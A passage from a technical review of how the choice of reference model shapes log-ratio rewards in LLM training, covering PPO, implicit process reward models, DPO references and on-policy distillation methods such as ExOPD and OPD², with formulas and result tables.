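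Σ_v π_SFT(v) · log ( π_SFT(v) / π_base(v) )

where v runs over all possible tokens. This is the KL divergence between the SFT and base models at that point in the answer, which is never negative. On average, then, writing another token can only add to the total, and stopping forgoes whatever the later tokens would have earned.

Giving the whole log-ratio as a reward at the final token stopped the runaway growth, but it can't have removed the incentive, because the token rewards add up to the same total and the developers used no discounting. The change made it harder for PPO to trace the reward back to earlier choices. PPO's estimate of how good a token was multiplies later rewards by 0.95 for each token of delay, so a reward 100 tokens later counts for only about 0.6% of its value unless a separately learned value model predicts it.

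The AlpacaEval scores suggest that some of the incentive remained. In all four rows of the table, the raw win rate rose by more than the length-controlled one. With medium overlap, the length-controlled rate fell slightly for both models while the raw rate rose by 5 and 9 points.

### Why SFT/base helped in PPO but not as a labeller

Both experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and included ratios of Mistral-7B models, so neither the prompts nor the model family explains the different outcomes. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of benchmarks, because the clearest benefits of Self-Rewarding PPO were on IFEval, which Xu and colleagues didn't run. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Self-Rewarding PPO gained 2 to 4 points with minimum overlap and lost up to 1 point with medium overlap, while training on SFT/base labels gained 0.4.

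The most important difference is probably in the starting models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's full post-training, so a reward for behaving more like a supervised model could do little to improve it. The models in Self-Rewarding PPO had only had supervised fine-tuning, and the Llama version followed instructions hardly better than its base model, so amplifying the changes from fine-tuning was more useful there.

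Another possibility is that a ratio works best on answers from its own numerator model. *Self-Rewarding PPO* suggests this, arguing that such a reward picks up subtle changes in the model's own answers. *RewardBench 2* offers indirect support, because reward models from a different lineage than the policy, or trained on different prompts, scored well on the benchmark but lagged in PPO. But those reward models also did well at picking the best of several answers, which is much closer to what the Hermes models had to do. A mismatch between the model scoring the answers and the model writing them also can't be the whole explanation, since DPO/SFT labels from the same mismatched family worked well on Llama's answers.

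Another difference is that PPO depends on how far apart the scores are, while labelling keeps only their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to improve the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reward variance is the spread of rewards across the answers that a model is likely to write. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 makes the lower bound on that time ten times higher, however accurate the reward is.

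Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward can give widely spread scores to one model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. The SFT/base reward may have given widely spread scores to the SFT model's own answers, which would have helped PPO despite the reward's mediocre accuracy. But Razin and colleagues didn't test log-ratio rewards, and PPO software often rescales rewards, which would remove some of the benefit.

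The KL penalty is a weaker explanation. It limits the damage from a flawed reward, and SimPO has no such penalty. But SFT/base labels left Llama's benchmark scores almost unchanged, so there was little damage to limit, and a KL penalty wouldn't have raised the scores.

No one has tested these explanations directly with log-ratio rewards. Two more runs would separate the effects of the starting model and the training method. One would use SFT/base to label the SFT model's own answers, then train the SFT model on those labels with SimPO. The other would train Llama-3-8B-Instruct by PPO on the Hermes SFT/base ratio. Comparing denominators would take another two PPO runs, both with a DPO model as the numerator but only one with the base model as the denominator.

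## Choosing the reference before the numerator is trained

Most of the pairs so far combined models that were already trained. If a developer chooses the denominator first and then trains the numerator against it, the numerator can adapt to that choice.

In theory, the numerator adapts completely to the reference it is trained against, so the log-ratio ranks answers to a prompt the same way whatever the reference is. In the three-answer example from the theory section, dividing a finished model by the wrong denominator put the best answer last. A new numerator trained against that denominator would have log-ratios of −1.64, −0.64 and +0.36, which have the right order and spacing.

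Training in practice uses limited data and starts from a particular model, so the reference can still affect how close the numerator gets to this ideal. Some experiments test the resulting log-ratio as a judge, while others test the quality of the text the numerator generates. A reference that helps with one may not help with the other.

### A score for every step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one normally requires a label for every step. A common way to produce these labels is to complete the solution several times from each step and count how often the result is correct. With ten steps and eight completions per step, each problem requires 80 completions.

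Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, avoid this cost. They write the reward for a whole answer as β times the log-ratio and train the numerator using only labels for whether each complete answer is right. To score part of an answer, they add up the same log-ratio over the first t tokens:

q_t = β · Σ_{i≤t} log ( π_num(y_i | x, y_{<i}) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_{<i}) )

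A step's score is the amount by which it raises or lowers q. Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit process reward model, and they prove that

q_t = β · log E_{π_ref}[ e^{r(x,y)/β} ]

where the average is over all the ways the reference model might complete the answer from that point. For example, let β be 1 and suppose the numerator is twice as likely as the reference to write a certain first step. There are two possible endings. The reference gives each a 50% chance, while the numerator gives them 90% and 10%. The probability ratios for the two complete answers are 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Their average under the reference is 2, which is exactly the ratio after the first step.

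The partial sum is therefore a forecast of the final log-ratio. The proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to one, so it holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. Whether the forecast is related to correctness depends on the training. The forecast averages over continuations from the reference model. With an SFT reference, a step is good if an SFT model could build on it, while with a base reference the average includes many continuations that no assistant would write.

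Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference tuning, as their reference. They trained the numerator from the same model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems. To test the reward, they had three models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, then used the reward to pick the solution whose lowest-scoring step scored highest. With a numerator trained with the DPO loss, the chosen solution was correct 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for single attempts and 47.8% for a process reward model trained on automatic step labels. A version trained on individual right-or-wrong labels reached 48.4% and needed about one thirty-ninth of the step-label model's computation.

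### A better judge can be a worse solver

Yuan and colleagues also had the trained numerators solve the MATH problems themselves. The denominator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solves 45.2% of them.

| Training loss | Numerator's accuracy as a solver | Gap to the denominator | Accuracy when the log-ratio picks the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 46.6 | +1.4 | 45.7 |
| NCA | 35.6 | −9.6 | 49.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.6 | −16.6 | 48.4 |
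| DPO | 25.8 | −19.4 | 50.4 |

These results are nearly the reverse of what the strong-over-weak hypothesis predicts. The only numerator that solves more problems than its denominator gives the worst reward, and the numerator that trails its denominator by the most gives the best one. Choosing the order of the models by benchmark score would put the DPO-trained model in the denominator and flip the sign of every reward.

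The hypothesis was about finished chat models and ArenaHard scores, so this doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' data. But it shows that a benchmark gap is a poor guide once someone has trained the numerator as a judge. It also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a model can recognise valid Hamiltonian cycles through its log-ratio even if it can't produce any.

### Dropping the reference

A log-ratio needs two models at scoring time, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether they could leave out the reference. They trained one numerator with the DPO loss and another with the same loss but no reference, then scored solutions with and without the reference. These are the results for picking one solution out of 64:

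| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | Solutions by Mistral-7B | By Llama-3.1-8B | By Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| Yes | No | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | Yes | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | No | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |

Leaving out the reference made little difference. It slightly lowered the scores on Mistral's solutions and slightly raised them on the other two models' solutions, but with 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

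On RewardBench, by contrast, every DPO model that Lambert and colleagues tested got worse without its reference. The results probably differ because length and vocabulary distort the reward less here. All the candidates are solutions to the same maths problem by the same model, and the reward depends on the worst step instead of a sum over the whole answer. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, where the paired answers are also very similar, dropping the reference didn't hurt on average either.

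Yuan and colleagues suggest another reason. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already gives good steps a high probability, so subtracting its log-probability removes some useful information. They think the subtraction would still help in reinforcement learning, because it gives a smaller reward for things the model already does well. If they are right about the lost information, a base model's likelihood should be less informative about quality, so subtracting it should remove less useful information, but they didn't test this.

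### What is wrong with the step scores

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the step scores from such a model are unreliable even when its scores for whole answers are good. Training constrains only the total. If a correct solution should have a total of 3, the model can fit the label equally well by putting the 3 on the key deduction or on a phrase that happens to be common in correct solutions.

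This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' proof. The partial sums are exact forecasts of the learned reward, averaged over every continuation the reference model could generate, but the labels cover only a few of those continuations. If the learned reward is wrong for the others, the forecast is wrong too.

Gao and colleagues propose an alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), which keeps the log-ratio and the SFT reference but changes the training target. At every point in the solution, it averages the log-ratio over the tokens written so far and trains this average to predict whether the final answer will be right. They compared it with the earlier implicit model and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model. The best-of-N columns give the accuracy of the chosen solutions on two maths benchmarks. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first error in a solution, if there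 is one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones.

| Starting model | Best-of-N: implicit | IPVRM | Explicit | ProcessBench: implicit | IPVRM | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
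| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The earlier implicit model is nearly as good as the others at choosing complete solutions in best-of-N tests but usually much worse at finding errors in ProcessBench. Gao and colleagues think this is partly because the tests differ in format. The reward models were trained on solutions with tagged steps, and the best-of-N candidates had the same tags, but the ProcessBench solutions didn't. With the largest model, the gap on ProcessBench shrinks to about 3 points.

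IPVRM fixes much of the problem without changing the denominator, so the weakness seems to lie mostly in how the numerator is trained. But even IPVRM's scores give little information about single tokens. In a check on 2,500 possible next tokens, the change in score from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether a solution continued from there was correct.

Implicit rewards also perform less well outside mathematics. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) used reward models to pick the best of five attempts at nine agent tasks, such as text games and using software tools. The implicit model raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.7, while an explicit one raised it to 61.5. On simulated science experiments, the implicit model lowered the score from 48.5 to 35.4. The explicit model also had step values from a tree search, so the two models differed in more than the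 form of the reward. But agent transcripts contain text from outside the model, and Oh and colleagues showed that the whole-answer formula fails when such text is present.

### A reference that follows the policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) gradually moves away from the SFT model it started as. PRIME, a method built on implicit process rewards, therefore keeps retraining the numerator on the policy's latest answers. When Gao and colleagues ran PRIME on their four models, it beat reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers by about 1 point on the two Qwen models, but trailed it by about half a point on the two Llama models.

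Retraining the numerator raises the question of whether to update the denominator as well. Gao and colleagues compared a fixed SFT reference with the version of the policy that wrote the latest batch of answers. They used IPVRM as the reward model and averaged accuracy over five maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed SFT reference | Current policy as reference |
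|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The current policy was the better reference both times, but the gains are small and appear to come from single runs. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the forecast formula, which averages over the reference's continuations. If the reference is the SFT model but the answers come from a policy that has moved away from it, estimating that average requires reweighting the answers, and the weights become more erratic as the two models diverge.

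A simpler possible explanation is that a fixed reference keeps rewarding the policy for changes it has already made. With the current policy as the reference, the reward for a token is log(π_num/π_policy), which falls to zero once the policy gives that token the same probability as the numerator.

For finished models, a denominator this recent would be a bad choice, since two nearly identical checkpoints differ mostly by noise. It works here because the numerator keeps learning from new right-or-wrong labels, so the signal doesn't have to come from an existing difference between the checkpoints. When retraining on Llama-3.2-1B, however, the reward model's accuracy fell towards chance unless Gao and colleagues corrected for problems where almost all the answers were right or almost all were wrong.

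### Stronger and mismatched references in DPO

DPO normally starts from an SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference, but nothing in the loss requires the two to be the same. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the starting model fixed and changed only the reference. They trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback: mistral-7b-sft-beta, which is Zephyr's parent, and tulu-2-7b, a fine-tuned Llama 2. As references, they tried each model itself and two stronger ones, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates at the best β for each reference:

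| Reference | Reference's own score | Trained from the Mistral SFT model | Trained from Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The SFT model itself | – | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The same Mistral reference added 4 points for the Mistral model but left Tulu worse than before training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, by far the strongest reference, did slightly worse than the ordinary choice when training Mistral and only slightly better when training Tulu. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained.

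The evidence for this is better for the Mistral models. Tulu's gain with the Llama reference is 0.7 points, less than the standard error of about 1 point, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't share a tokenizer.

The DPO loss suggests why compatibility matters. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it is

−log σ( β · [ (log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) − (log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

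The reference affects the comparison between two answers only through its margin, the difference between its log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. Training pushes the numerator's margin above the reference's on each pair. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, the two margins start equal, so any increase in the numerator's margin is enough. A stronger model related to the starting model can have a larger margin on pairs where it ranks the answers more accurately, which requires a larger increase from the numerator. An unrelated model's margins also reflect its vocabulary, formatting and pretraining data, so exceeding them may mean learning things unrelated to the preferences.

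The bar set by the reference matters less as β gets smaller. At β = 1 the loss is nearly satisfied once the numerator is a few nats above the bar, so moving the bar by 20 nats changes training greatly. At β = 0.01 the numerator has to clear the bar by hundreds of nats, so another 20 make little difference. Mistral's results fit this, with scores across the three references ranging from 10.99 to 19.58 at β = 0.1 but only from 15.37 to 17.18 at β = 0.01. Tulu's results don't fit as well, because training with the Mistral reference produced a degenerate model at every β of 0.1 or below.

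Part of Mistral's gain may also come from imitating its reference. The trained model reached 20.25, almost the same as the reference. It still reached 18.74 at β = 10, where the loss trains the model to do little more than match the reference's margins.

The reference can also be a later post-training checkpoint of the same model. Liu and colleagues retrained the original SFT model using their best DPO model, which had scored 16.24, as the reference. One value of β gave 16.75, but the other four gave 14.80 to 15.20, so this shows no clear benefit. *Pre-DPO* (2025), by contrast, reports that a "guiding" reference model improves already well-tuned methods without external models or extra data.

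*sDPO* (2024) compared references for two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. Intel-7B-DPO, a preference-tuned model, was a better reference than either the SFT model itself or the much larger SOLAR-0-70B. *sDPO* credits the preference tuning. But Intel's model is also based on Mistral 7B, while SOLAR-0-70B is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so its compatibility with the models being trained would explain the result equally well.

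These results conflict with the idea that a denominator should be as weak as possible, but they measure the quality of the numerator's outputs. Neither paper used the resulting log-ratios to rank answers from outside the training data, so a reference that improves the numerator's outputs might still make the log-ratio worse at ranking such answers.

Removing the reference from the loss did more harm here than it did for Yuan and colleagues. The Mistral model's score fell from 16.25 to 12.84, and its average answer grew to 745 tokens, about twice as long as with DPO. Liu and colleagues also tried the SFT model without the prompt as the denominator, so that the reward measured how much the prompt raised an answer's probability. With this denominator, the model scored 13.63 and its answers were of normal length.

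### Which supervised checkpoint to start from

Supervised fine-tuning produces many checkpoints, and developers usually keep the one with the lowest validation loss, which best predicts held-out example answers. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is often the wrong checkpoint for preference tuning, which depends on telling good answers from bad ones rather than on imitation. Their method, RewardRank, estimates how well each checkpoint already agrees with the preference data, without further training. On the Zephyr recipe, the checkpoint it selected raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines. An increase of that size would take a baseline of 12% to about 20%.

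*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that both reference models and preference-tuned models rank answers poorly by likelihood on most preference datasets. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Mistral SFT model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out pairs.

RewardRank uses the selected checkpoint as both the denominator and the starting point for training, so its gain doesn't show that the checkpoint is a better denominator. The gain could come entirely from the starting point, because a model that begins with better rankings has less to correct. Separating the two effects would require Liu and colleagues' design, which starts training from one checkpoint and uses another as the reference.

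The log-ratio's accuracy seems to depend much less on how well the reference ranks answers. After DPO at the best β, the Mistral model's likelihood ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly, while its log-ratio to the SFT model ranked 75.1% correctly. The SFT model alone ranked the wrong answer higher in more than half of the pairs. The log-ratio's accuracy still stayed between 71.8% and 76.6% at every β tested, because training had fitted the numerator to compensate for the denominator's mistakes.

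### Several references at once

Another option is to avoid choosing and use several references together. Suppose the KL penalty is a weighted sum over K references with weights α₁ to α_K that add up to one. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, explain that the exact solution then has the same form as with a single reference, and the log-ratio becomes

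log π(y | x) − Σ_k α_k · log π_k(y | x)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The adjustable reward from the theory section, which gave the supervised stage a weight of λ, is the case with two references. It puts a weight of λ on the base model and 1 − λ on the SFT model.

The main existing method, multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), approximates this average with a harmonic mean of the probabilities, which stays close to the smallest value being averaged. If two equally weighted references give an answer log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the exact formula subtracts −50, while the approximation subtracts about −59. A single reference that assigns an answer a very low probability can therefore dominate the reward.

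Wu and Echarghaoui tested MRPO and a simpler method that sums a separate DPO loss for each reference. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 5,000 preference pairs at a time, using seven instruction-tuned references with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also designed new ways to weight the references, such as favoring those that rank validation pairs more accurately.

The new weights worked better than the original ones, but ordinary DPO with one reference usually worked better still. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, six of the seven references used alone beat every combination. The seventh, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium, was the largest reference and the worst on its own. On UltraFeedback, only the simpler method with accuracy-based weights beat the single references, and its lead was within the uncertainty.

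A reference's accuracy at ranking answers was also a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. The correlation was 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback, where the standard error was 0.31. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference hardly matters, because most of the signal comes from the preference pairs and the reference mainly keeps the model's text coherent.

Liu and colleagues found much larger differences between references, but the two experiments aren't very comparable. Wu and Echarghaoui divided every log-ratio by the answer's length, which shrinks the bars set by a mismatched reference from tens of nats to a fraction of a nat. They didn't tune β for each reference, and they tested how well the trained model ranked held-out pairs instead of how well it wrote. Their references also performed similarly to one another, which they acknowledge could have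 hidden an effect. Neither experiment included a purely pretrained reference, so neither shows whether a trained numerator can make up for a base denominator as easily as for an SFT one.

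## Distillation: subtracting the teacher's earlier checkpoint or the student's

Plain on-policy distillation (OPD) already uses a log-ratio reward. The reward for each token of the student's answer is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the current student. This reward disappears once the two models agree, so training pushes the student to match the teacher, and the student rarely ends up much better. During 2026, several groups tried to get more out of a teacher by subtracting the log-probability under a model other than the current student, but they differed on which model to use.

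### How a reference model enters distillation

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that OPD is a special case of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. OPD minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), where π is the student and π_T the teacher. That is the same as maximising

E_{y∼π}[ log π_T(y | x) − log π(y | x) ]

over answers y that the student writes. Now take any third model, π_ref, and add and subtract its log-probability:

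E_{y∼π}[ log ( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the training objective from the theory section, with β = 1 and the teacher's log-ratio to π_ref as the reward. Because π_ref appears in both terms, it cancels. Training would produce the same student whether π_ref were the student's starting checkpoint, the teacher's base model or an unrelated model.

The generalised version, G-OPD, gives the reward a weight λ:

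λ · E_{y∼π}[ log ( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best possible student then satisfies

log π(y | x) = log π_T(y | x) + (λ − 1) · log ( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

With λ = 1, the middle term vanishes and the student copies the teacher. With λ between 0 and 1, the student lands between the reference and the teacher. With λ above 1, it continues past the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this case ExOPD and usually set λ to 1.25, which gives the log-ratio to the reference a quarter of the weight of plain imitation.

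In practice, each token gets credit only for its own reward. This is probably why token-by-token log-ratios are usable here but failed in Self-Rewarding PPO, where each token also got credit for later tokens' rewards. ExOPD's answers are still longer than plain OPD's.

### Overshooting the teacher

The first experiments used a matched pair. Yang and colleagues took Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode (where it answers without a long reasoning trace first) and trained one copy by reinforcement learning on maths and another on code. They then distilled each of these teachers back into the original Qwen3-4B, which also served as the reference. The scores are averages over four maths competitions and three coding benchmarks:

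| | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| OPD | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The student outperformed both teachers. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the maths teacher's score only to 46.9, so stopping the teacher's training early does not fully explain ExOPD's lead. But when the teachers had trained for 1,200 steps, ExOPD's lead over the maths teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3.

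Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then favors tokens whose log-ratios are far too large, the same "NetMessage" problem seen in contrastive decoding.

The starting checkpoints are called "base" models here, but Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode is a fully post-trained chat model. The pretrained checkpoint is a separate release, Qwen3-4B-Base. The denominator is a post-training checkpoint, so these results don't show the effect of subtracting a pretrained model.

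The next experiments used a much larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, with the student's own starting checkpoint as the reference. On the maths average, a 1.7B student reached 23.1 with OPD and 25.4 with ExOPD, while a 4B student reached 42.6 and 45.3, all well below the teacher's 59.7. The ratio still helped even though this pair isn't matched, since the 30B teacher wasn't trained from the 1.7B student.

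### Correcting the reference

Yang and colleagues expected the student's checkpoint to be a noisy denominator for a larger teacher, because the ratio also includes everything a larger model knows and a smaller one doesn't. Their "reward correction" subtracts the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning instead. In an invented example with two tokens, ExOPD at λ = 1.25 multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by the fourth root of its ratio to the reference, before rescaling the total to one:

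| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher after reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Teacher before reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Student's starting checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Multiplier, student's checkpoint as reference | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Multiplier, teacher's earlier checkpoint as reference | 1.05 | 1.78 |

The larger teacher model already gave token A a high probability before reinforcement learning, which hardly changed it. Reinforcement learning made token B ten times as likely. Using the student's checkpoint as the denominator boosts A, while using the teacher's earlier checkpoint mostly boosts B.

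No pre-RL version of the 30B teacher was available, so Yang and colleagues tested the correction with their own 4B maths and code teachers and a 1.7B student. Replacing the student's checkpoint in the denominator with the original Qwen3-4B raised ExOPD's average scores in both maths and code. The correction is possible only if someone kept the teacher's earlier checkpoint, and scoring every token with a 4B reference takes more computation than with a 1.7B one.

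This is one of the few experiments that change the denominator while keeping the numerator fixed. Subtracting the teacher's earlier checkpoint worked better than subtracting the student's, even though it left a smaller gap in maths scores. The maths teacher scores 30.6 points above its own earlier checkpoint and 37.2 above the 1.7B student. These are maths scores, not ArenaHard scores, but choosing the denominator with the larger gap would have led to the worse result.

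In November, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported stronger evidence that subtracting the student's checkpoint can hurt. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, they ran ExOPD as a baseline for their own method, SD-OPD, which subtracts the student's pretrained base. Every ExOPD run used the student's starting checkpoint as the reference and a λ of 1.25. With Qwen3 teachers, ExOPD beat OPD in all four teacher–student pairs, by 1.3 to 4.3 points on an average of six maths benchmarks. With MiMo-7B-RL as the teacher, which Xiaomi pretrained separately from Qwen3, a Qwen3-1.7B student scored 50.65 after OPD and 44.40 after ExOPD, with lower scores on all six benchmarks.

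Plain OPD did better with MiMo as the teacher than with the 30B Qwen3 model (43.15), so a bad teacher doesn't explain the drop. Differences in vocabulary don't explain it either, because Fang and colleagues restricted both methods to the tokens that the two families share. The reference cancels in plain OPD, so the 6.25-point drop must come from the extra quarter of log(π_MiMo / π_Qwen), unless it is partly noise between single runs. That ratio rewards every difference between MiMo and Qwen3, much as the Llama/Gemma ratio in the theory section scored "Freedom" above "Love". The obvious fix would be to subtract an earlier MiMo checkpoint instead, which Fang and colleagues didn't try.

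### Subtracting the teacher's pretrained base

On-Policy Delta Distillation (OPD²) does use a base model in the strict sense. Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, start from what they call the delta signal:

log π_T(y_t | x, y_{<t}) − log π_T-base(y_t | x, y_{<t})

Here π_T-base is the teacher before any post-training. It is Qwen3-4B-Base for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base for the 30B Qwen3 teachers, and Gemma-4-31B for Gemma-4-31B-it. The signal therefore covers all post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heo and colleagues want to pass on what the teacher learned in post-training and leave out the preferences it already had.

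The delta signal has no student in it, so it never tells the student to stop. A student that followed it all the way would put all its probability on whichever token had the highest ratio. OPD² handles this in two steps:

1. Subtract the average delta signal over the tokens the student might have written at that position, weighted by the student's own probabilities. This leaves a positive score for tokens that post-training favoured more than the typical alternative, and a negative score for the others.
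2. Compute the plain OPD reward in the same centred form, and skip the token unless the two scores have the same sign.

Suppose post-training made the teacher more likely to produce "therefore", but the student is already more likely to produce it than the teacher is. The delta score is positive and the OPD score is negative, so the student learns nothing from that token. Once the student and teacher assign the same probabilities to every token, every OPD score is zero and training stops.

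Heo and colleagues trained on a mixture of maths, science and code questions for 100 steps. They also ran ExOPD with the teacher's pretrained base as its reference, so ExOPD and OPD² share a denominator in this comparison and differ in how they use it. These are averages over seven maths benchmarks:

| Student | Before | OPD | ExOPD | OPD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking | 34.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
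| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 45.8 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 46.9 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 59.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 73.3 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, thinking | 60.6 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 67.8 |

The thinking rows are more impressive because the students were already good, and OPD² improved all four while plain OPD made them worse. OPD² also had the best average of the three methods on code and science for every student. On code, though, all three methods lowered Gemma's score, from 55.2 to 36.9 with OPD, 45.1 with ExOPD and 49.5 with OPD².

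An ablation on Qwen3-1.7B shows that the gain comes mainly from the delta signal. Heo and colleagues kept the centring and the sign test but replaced the delta signal with the plain OPD reward, which makes the current student the denominator instead of the teacher's base. In non-thinking mode, maths fell from 54.6 to 50.5 and code from 29.4 to 22.5. In thinking mode, maths fell from 62.7 to 57.4. Removing the centring or the sign test changed the averages by at most 1.2 points and sometimes raised them. Running the extra model lengthened training by 24 to 28% for the Qwen3 students and 8% for Gemma.

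These are the best results so far for a base denominator. They look odd next to the preference-labelling experiment, where SFT/base labels barely improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the numerators are very different. Xu and colleagues' SFT model had only been trained to imitate example answers, while these teachers had been through long post-training for reasoning. In a reasoning model, the supervised stage may also teach much of the reasoning, so a reward that includes that stage could teach more than style.

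The same group then tested other languages in *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3 students on equal numbers of English, Korean and Japanese questions with a 30B Qwen3 teacher. For Qwen3-1.7B in non-thinking mode, OPD² raised the average score on two benchmarks by 8.5 points in English (to 63.6), 11.0 in Korean (to 51.9) and 14.8 in Japanese (to 52.0). It beat plain OPD by 2.1, 3.1 and 4.0 points, respectively.

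Training on English questions alone gave similar Korean and Japanese scores (52.6 and 53.4), but the student often stopped answering in the language of the question. After English-only OPD², 48.3% of its answers to Korean questions were in Korean, compared with 83.6% after English-only OPD. For Japanese, the figures were 29.6% and 40.5%. A base denominator rewards everything that post-training changed, which may include a habit of answering in English. Mixing in Korean and Japanese questions brought the share of OPD² answers in the question's language back above 90% for both languages.

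### Learning from a weaker teacher

If the useful part of a teacher is its difference from an earlier checkpoint, the teacher doesn't have to be better than the student. Reinforcement learning takes much less compute on a small model, so a developer could run it there and transfer the difference to a large one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly added a small model's fine-tuning log-ratio to a large model's log-probabilities while generating text. Two methods from July 2026 train the change into the large model instead.

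Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, maximise

E_{y∼π}[ log ( π_T(y | x) / π_T-before(y | x) ) ] − α · KL(π ‖ π_start)

where π_T-before is the small teacher before reinforcement learning and π_start is the student's own starting checkpoint. In G-OPD, one reference model does two jobs: it is the denominator of the reward and also the model that the student should stay near. Direct-OPD gives the jobs to two different models. Its ideal student is

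π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · ( π_T(y | x) / π_T-before(y | x) )^{1/α}

so the student keeps its own knowledge and adds the teacher's change on top.

The main teacher pair was JustRL-1.5B minus R1-Distill-1.5B. The second of these is an SFT model, fine-tuned on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and JustRL is the same model after reinforcement learning on maths. JustRL scores 51.3 on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 37.5 on AIME 2025. Three students learned from the pair:

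| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

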